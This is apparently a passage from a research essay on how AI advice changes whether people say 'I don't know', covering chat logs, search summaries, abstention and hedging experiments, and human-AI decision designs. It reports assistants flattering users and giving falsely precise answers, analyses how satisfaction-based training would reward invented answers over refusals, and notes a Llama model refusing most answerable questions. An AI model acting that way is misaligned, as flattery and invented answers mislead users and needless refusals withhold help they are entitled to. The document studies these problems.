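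Some of these conversations partly resemble the film experiments. In the moderate and severe cases of distorted beliefs, the assistant most often flattered users by confirming what they already thought. The next most common problem was false precision, which meant giving specific answers about things nobody could know from the conversation. The most frequent subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. If someone asks whether her boyfriend loves her, a sensible friend who has never met him would say "I don't know". A user who accepts a confident yes or no from the assistant has made up her mind when she had good reason to remain undecided.

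But the log begins when the user asks, so we can't tell from it whether she was undecided until then or had made up her mind weeks earlier and wanted someone to agree with her. The researchers found that users commonly sought confirmation of their beliefs and built on that confirmation, which suggests that many already had a view. The sample also doesn't include comparable people who had the same question but no assistant to ask.

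Researchers could learn more from such logs by classifying what users say about their own doubts. They could measure how often people stop expressing doubt while talking to an assistant by counting conversations that open with something like "I've no idea whether to believe him" and later contain a firm statement either way. They could also count changes from a firm view to doubt. These counts wouldn't show how many people would have made up their minds without the assistant.

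Logs also miss checks that people make outside the chat. In Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context when Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a program, than when it didn't. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, which gives the sample as nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, takes this to mean that people check less when the output looks polished. That may be right, but people can also test a program by running it, as one of Lee and colleagues' participants did with a web application that Claude had written, and such a test may not appear in the chat log.

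### What people do after an AI summary

Browsing records capture one kind of outside check, a visit to another website. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults shared their browsing for March 2025. Their browsing included almost 69,000 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without |
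|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows AI summaries more often for some searches than for others, and 60% of searches beginning with a word like "who" or "why" produced one. People who type a question may want only a quick fact, whether or not they see a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the same data but adjusted for such differences and for each person's habits. Summaries were still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions. The link with ending a session was much weaker for searches phrased as questions, which are the most like the film questions. A summary was associated with an estimated 20% higher odds of stopping after questions, compared with about 60% higher odds after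 other short searches. Without a summary, people were already more likely to stop after a question.

Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some participants may have seen a different page in March.

The causal evidence comes from a field experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. (A different Agarwal led the fact-checking research.) For a random group of participants, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual, and a smaller group used Google's conversational AI Mode. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, gives later figures from the experiment.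 When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People who had the summaries did not consider the search results better or the information easier to find.

AI summaries cause people to visit fewer websites, but a missing click doesn't show whether someone accepted the summary. Suppose two people search for the colour of the turtle and read that it is grey. One believes it and closes the browser. The other thinks it sounds wrong but can't be bothered to look further, and closes the browser still not knowing. The first has deferred to the AI and the second has suspended judgment, but their browsing records are identical.

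A click is ambiguous too. Someone may open a page to check the summary or to buy the film. She may also believe the first page she opens without question, and so defer to a website instead of an AI. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) makes a related point about search quality, noting that an answer on the results page can satisfy someone who never clicks, and that someone who does click may end up disappointed.

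Totals in the press are even harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an analysis in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That total combines searches with and without a summary, and in the Pew data people often left a results page without clicking even when it had no summary.

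People seem to visit outside websites even less often from chatbots. In records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions involve nothing to look up, such as rewriting a letter, and the researchers could not see what people had typed. They also left out visits to search engines, so a user who doubted ChatGPT and opened Google to check would not be counted.

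### Counting "unsure" entries at work

Surveys and usage records contain what people said, asked or clicked. To measure judgment suspension, researchers need a setting where people regularly have to give an answer but can also record that they don't have one, as on many workplace forms. Suppose a company's customer-service staff record the cause of each complaint by choosing from a list that includes "unsure", which sends the complaint to a specialist. The company then adds an AI system that suggests a cause.

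The share of "unsure" entries might have fallen anyway as staff gained experience, so comparing it before and after the change would only be a start. The company should switch the suggestions on for a randomly chosen half of the staff and compare the two halves. In this invented example, both halves start with the same share of "unsure" entries.

| Share of "unsure" entries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
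| Staff with suggestions | 12% | 5% |
| Staff without suggestions | 12% | 10% |

The estimated effect of the suggestions is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

(5 − 12) − (10 − 12) = −5 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the AI's effect at −7 points, including 2 points that had nothing to do with the AI.

Organisations can run such experiments on a large scale. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a similar one that the Washington Post ran before it launched AI answers in its site search. Of the 37,561 readers analysed, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the search results and the rest saw only the results. The newspaper varied the daily share of readers who got AI answers, so the researchers had to account for when each reader entered the experiment. A company could avoid this by keeping the share constant. The experiment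 studied what readers went on to read, so it is useful here only as an example of the method.

A company that won't randomise could introduce the AI suggestions office by office and compare offices that have them with offices still waiting. This is weaker than randomising, because managers may start with the offices keenest on AI. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts, on a date that users had no say in.

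The number of staff matters more than the number of complaints, because some people write "unsure" much more readily than others. With 1,000 unrelated complaints in each group, the difference between 10% and 5% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. But if each group consists of ten people who handle 100 complaints each, the complaints are not unrelated. Let m be the number of complaints per person and ρ the correlation between two entries by the same person. The variance grows by a factor of

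1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 10.9 and the standard error rises to nearly 4 points, so the company could easily miss a 5-point fall. Comparing each person with their own earlier rate would recover some of the lost precision.

The form needs to be the same for both groups. If the AI's suggestion is already filled in, accepting it takes no effort, while choosing "unsure" takes an extra click. A fall in "unsure" answers would then partly reflect people's reluctance to make that click. Showing the suggestion beside an empty box would prevent this.

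The company also needs to know whether the additional answers are right. Normally a specialist would see only the complaints marked "unsure", so nobody would discover mistakes in the others. Specialists should therefore recheck a random sample of all complaints without seeing the original entry or the AI's suggestion. As with indeterminate medical results, fewer "unsure" entries are an improvement only if the benefit of fewer referrals outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes.

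## Experiments with AI that abstains and with people who judge first

If AI suggestions make a company's staff write "unsure" less often, the company could have the system sometimes give no suggestion, or show each suggestion only after staff have made their own entry. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas, but they have mostly measured how often people accept advice or answer correctly, not how often they decline to answer. The film experiments tested only one remedy, money, which raised judgment suspension among people with AI advice by at most 6 percentage points.

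### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI system abstains when it declines to give an answer or a recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. They recruited 600 people on Prolific for a preregistered experiment on personal finance, and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks for bots, attention and understanding of the instructions. Each person made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice.

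The AI gave 213 participants advice on every decision. For the other 242, it gave no advice on two of the third through sixth decisions, and the screen showed "No advice available." The researchers picked these two decisions at random, although they had told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help. If the AI had abstained only on hard decisions, for example, the researchers could not have separated the effect of abstention from the effect of difficulty.

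On the last two decisions, everyone got advice again. It always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

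Abstention had significantly different effects on the two groups, though the 5-point fall could by itself be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first answers were right.

Abstention seems to have kept confident people willing to accept corrections, rather than making them more willing than they were at the start. When their first answer was wrong, they initially accepted the AI's correction about 60% of the time in both conditions. Later, those who always got advice accepted only 41% of corrections, while those whose AI had abstained accepted 67%.

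When one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch to the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. This weakens the comparison, because confident people may simply have tired of the needless corrections. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often the AI had disagreed with people and how often they later accepted its advice. But only about half of the 115 confident people were in the group that got these corrections, so the test could easily have missed a link.

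The researchers' explanation is cognitive burden, the mental effort of reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgment. Participants rated this effort on a five-point scale after their last decision. Confident people reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 compared with 2.6), while everyone else averaged 2.8 in both conditions.

Burden probably explains only a small part of the result. By the researchers' estimate, it accounts for 2.3 of the 15 points by which acceptance rose among confident people. Their analysis found almost no remaining effect of abstention, which might suggest that there was nothing else to explain. But it assumed that any remaining effect was the same for everyone. Confident people made up about a quarter of the sample, so the two changes in the table nearly cancel out:

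0.25 × 15.1 − 0.75 × 5.3 = −0.2 points.

An average near zero is therefore what one would expect even if burden explained very little.

All the AI's advice was good, so every abstention withheld something useful. About a quarter of people's first answers were wrong on the opening two decisions. If people accept 60% of corrections, 100 abstentions would leave

100 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 15

mistakes uncorrected. A real system would do less damage if it abstained mainly when its advice was likely to be wrong.

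Participants always had to choose an option, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI that abstains makes people readier to do the same.

### Why people prefer an invented answer to a refusal

An AI that abstains may also annoy its users. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare the replies, some correct and some invented. Most participants also saw two or four refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question."

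Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with refusals that came without an explanation averaged 1.2. The published differences imply averages of roughly 3.0 for invented answers and 3.8 for correct ones.

They also rated invented answers as less accurate than correct ones, so they had some idea that something was wrong. But the ratings imply that they gave invented answers an average of about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale. Most people apparently preferred an answer that might be right to no answer, rather than knowingly choosing a falsehood over an honest refusal. That preference is understandable when nothing depends on the answer.

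Giving a reason for refusing increased satisfaction when refusals were rare. Some participants read that the AI had refused because it found too little information or conflicting information. This explanation raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, which could be due to chance.

These preferences matter because developers use people's ratings to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a developer rewarded a model with exactly the satisfaction scores from this experiment, which are about 3.8 for a correct answer, 3.0 for an invented one and 1.5 for an average refusal. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected reward for answering is

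3.8q + 3.0(1 − q).

This is at least 3.0 even when q is zero, so the model would learn never to refuse. If the developer wanted it to refuse whenever q was below 50%, a wrong answer would have to score −0.8, because

0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 1.5.

Developers don't train models on satisfaction alone, but the calculation shows how strongly they would have to penalise wrong answers to overcome these preferences. Nahar and colleagues also cite research arguing that accuracy tests encourage guessing too, because a model may earn credit for a guess but earns none for admitting ignorance.

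The pressure may be weaker if developers ask people to rate the whole system. After all 18 replies, participants rated the AI's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, among other things, and the ratings were about the same whether or not it had refused. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the AI that never refused, rating it 0.4 points higher. Participants rated the answers given by the AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of the AI that always answered.

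A model can also refuse too much. In one test that Nahar and colleagues describe, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but it refused 57% of the answerable questions. Someone who relied on it would avoid many errors but miss a lot of good information.

Abstention may be easier to accept from a specialised tool. AVA, an assistant built on more than 4,000 World Bank reports, answers "I don't know" when the reports don't support an answer, gives a brief reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied its use by over 2,200 people in 116 countries and interviewed 20 of them. Abstentions helped users understand what the system covered. This is fairly limited information, since the answer may well exist outside the reports. The researchers measured how people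 used AVA and how much time users thought it saved, but not whether users left their own questions open after it abstained.

### Hedged answers

An AI can also give an answer and express doubt about it. In a 2024 experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues found that first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less confident in a language model's answers and less reliant on them. Karnatak and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, add that such hedging can improve people's accuracy.

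Koriat and Goldsmith's model suggests how hedging by an AI could lead people to suspend judgment again. Someone who answers only when she thinks an answer has at least a 50% chance of being right will write down the AI's "grey" if she gives it a 70% chance. If the AI had begun its reply with "I'm not sure, but", she might have given "grey" only a 40% chance and written "I don't know". Hedging would make no difference to someone who copies "grey" without considering how likely it is to be right.

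If the reply had been "I'm not sure, but it's green", the same hedge would have kept her from accepting a correct answer. Hedges therefore help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Later experiments showed people the AI's doubt as a number, with mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, who saw calibrated probabilities, put in more effort when the AI was nearly undecided. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had less success with similarity scores. In one of their experiments, 77 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. They always saw the AI's verdict, and for half of the pairs they also saw a score for how similar the faces were. For the other half, they could ask to see the score. The AI classified any pair scoring above 60% as a match, so a score of 62% was a close call.

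Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people could ask for the score, they asked on 12.6% of pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less often than usual. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked when they already doubted the verdict. Since the verdict was usually right, their doubts often led them to the wrong answer.

### When the AI doesn't know either

None of these experiments measured whether people say "I don't know" more often when an AI does, but the failed queries in Study 1a hint that they may. Marcoccia and colleagues put these failures at about 10% of requests, and the suspension rate with AI access was 6.4% in that study, compared with 2.6% in Study 1b.

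Suppose people in Study 1a also suspended judgment 2.6% of the time when the system worked, and asked about every question. Let x be their rate of suspension when it failed. Then

0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1x = 6.4,

which makes x about 41%. The baseline rates in the two studies were 36% and 44%, so people who asked for an answer and got none seem to have said "I don't know" about as often as people who had no AI at all. This is a rough inference from two different samples, and an error message isn't the same as an AI admitting ignorance. But it suggests that the effect of AI advice goes away when the answer does.

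Researchers could test this properly by repeating Study 4 and replacing the AI's reply with "I don't know" on a random half of each participant's questions. In Study 4, people without AI or stakes declined 34.5% of the questions. If participants declined the same share when the AI abstained, its "I don't know" would merely have left them to decide for themselves. If they declined more, say 50%, the reply itself would have made them more cautious, perhaps because it made the question seem harder or admitting ignorance seem more acceptable.

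The questions that the AI did answer would be just as interesting. If people still declined only 1.2% of those, their overall rate of suspension would be

0.5 × 34.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 17.9%.

A higher rate on the questions the AI answered would mean that seeing it abstain on others had made people doubt its answers more. Nahar and colleagues' accuracy ratings suggest that this effect would be small.

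### Advice after a first answer

The other way to protect people's judgment is to change when they see advice. In Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, 86 people each judged 120 pairs of faces. They got no advice on a third of the pairs and saw the AI's verdict beside the faces on another third. On the remaining pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. They could then keep their answer or change it. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

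People kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when correct advice contradicted it.

| AI's verdict | What the person did | Pairs | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed from the start | 827 | Right |
| Right | Disagreed, then switched | 58 | Right |
| Right | Disagreed and kept their answer | 40 | Wrong |
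| Wrong | Disagreed and kept their answer | 47 | Right |
| Wrong | Disagreed, then switched | 9 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Made the same mistake | 19 | Wrong |

People gave 883 right answers before seeing any advice and 932 after. The advice led them to correct 58 mistakes and make 9 new ones. But because they could keep their first answers, they also stuck with 40 wrong ones when the AI was right.

When people saw the AI's verdict from the start, they judged about 923 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. When they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, they judged about 932 correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Per 1,000 pairs, seeing the verdict from the start led to 56 mistakes where the AI was right and 21 where it was wrong, compared with 40 and 28 when people answered first. Answering first was meant to protect people from wrong advice, but they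 made more mistakes where the AI was wrong.

The 19 shared mistakes explain this. If a person and the AI both wrongly decide that two photographs show the same man, they agree, so the person doesn't look again. When the researchers left out these mistakes, people did better with delayed advice than with immediate advice.

Letting people decide when to see the advice didn't improve overall accuracy either. In an earlier experiment with 80 people, participants asked for the verdict on 27% of pairs. They were more likely to follow it when they had asked, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct verdicts that would have helped.

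Participants had to answer "match" or "mismatch". A designer who wanted to allow "I don't know" would have to decide whether that answer should trigger advice, since it doesn't contradict the AI's verdict. If it doesn't trigger advice, people's judgment stays suspended, but they never see an answer that is probably right. If it does, they are in much the same position as the film participants, who saw an answer and almost never declined. Asking for a first answer may therefore protect people who have an opinion but do little for people who have none.

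### A second person to break ties

Another method never shows people the AI's answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that decision is final. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

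The tree was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of skin lesions and an AI system about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Let h be the doctor's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, and assume that the second doctor is as good as the first. The tree's accuracy is then

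ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah = 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 92.8%.

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with her. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with it.

This is too optimistic, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person chose the right answer 71% of the time if the AI was right, but 47% of the time if it was wrong. By contrast, people who received ordinary advice adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The table applies these rates to 1,000 lesions.

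| Who is right at first | Lesions | Right in the end with a second doctor | Right in the end with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 128 | 61 |
| Only the doctor | 80 | 38 | 64 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **886** | **845** |

The tree produces 41 more correct diagnoses than AI advice does, but it requires a second doctor to examine the 260 lesions on which the first doctor and the AI disagree, or about six for each additional correct diagnosis. That extra work may be worthwhile for diagnosing cancer but not for answering a quiz about films.

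Of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, the tree still gets 52 wrong, because the second doctor makes the same mistake as the first. With ordinary advice, doctors get 119 wrong. The tree does worse when only the doctor is right. The AI alone would have got 900 right in this example, more than either method. Keeping people involved therefore lowers accuracy here, and only other reasons, such as accountability, could justify it.

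The tree's advantage depends on the AI being right fairly often. Across all ten sets of data, it was about 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would do better whenever the AI's accuracy was above

11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9) = 53%.

This figure applies only if people resist wrong advice as firmly as they did in these data. The film participants resisted it much less, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

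Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results from decisions that people had made alone, so nobody has yet tested the tree live in these ten tasks. In live use, a second doctor might guess that she had been given a case because of a disagreement, and examine it more carefully or more nervously.

The tree also requires a decision on every case. In the deepfake data, people answered with a slider, and some left it exactly in the middle. The researchers replaced each of these undecided responses with a random choice, because their method required a definite answer.

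An organisation could instead use disagreement as a reason to suspend judgment. In the example, the first doctor and the AI agree about 740 of the 1,000 lesions and are right about 720 of them, or 97%. The hospital could report those results and mark the other 260 as indeterminate until further tests. It would give fewer answers but make far fewer mistakes, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did when they could decline to answer. The 97% would be lower if doctors and the AI often made the same mistakes, because this method wouldn't catch them.

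### Teaching people how AI fails

Training might help people reject bad advice without changing the AI or the order of events, but it can also lead them to trust all advice less. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which researchers gave participants different figures for the AI's accuracy, while its real accuracy stayed the same. People followed the AI more when the stated figure was higher. In another experiment, people's decisions shifted towards the AI's even when they were told to ignore it.

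Warnings can do some good. Nahar and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people who had help such as warnings were better at rating invented answers as less accurate than correct ones. But a warning that only makes people less willing to switch to the AI's answer could easily lower their accuracy. In the face-matching example, people switched to the AI's answer on 58 pairs where it was right and 9 where it was wrong. If a warning halved both numbers, people would avoid about 4 mistakes and make 29 new ones, and their accuracy would fall from 93.2% to about 90.7%.

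Useful training would have to teach people which answers to doubt. For the film questions, the lesson might be that language models are less reliable about small visual details. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a lesson makes people say "I don't know" more often.

An experiment could give the lesson to a random half of participants and then ask everyone questions about films, with AI advice. Some questions would be about visual details that the model gets wrong, and others about facts that it gets right, such as who directed the film. If trained participants declined to answer more of the visual questions but no more of the factual ones, they would have learned when to doubt the AI. If they declined more of both, they would only have become more suspicious of it, and would give up correct answers as well as avoid wrong ones.

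The lesson would also need regular updates. Someone trained to distrust every AI answer about a visual detail would have rejected ChatGPT-5.5's correct answers to the five film questions it got right.
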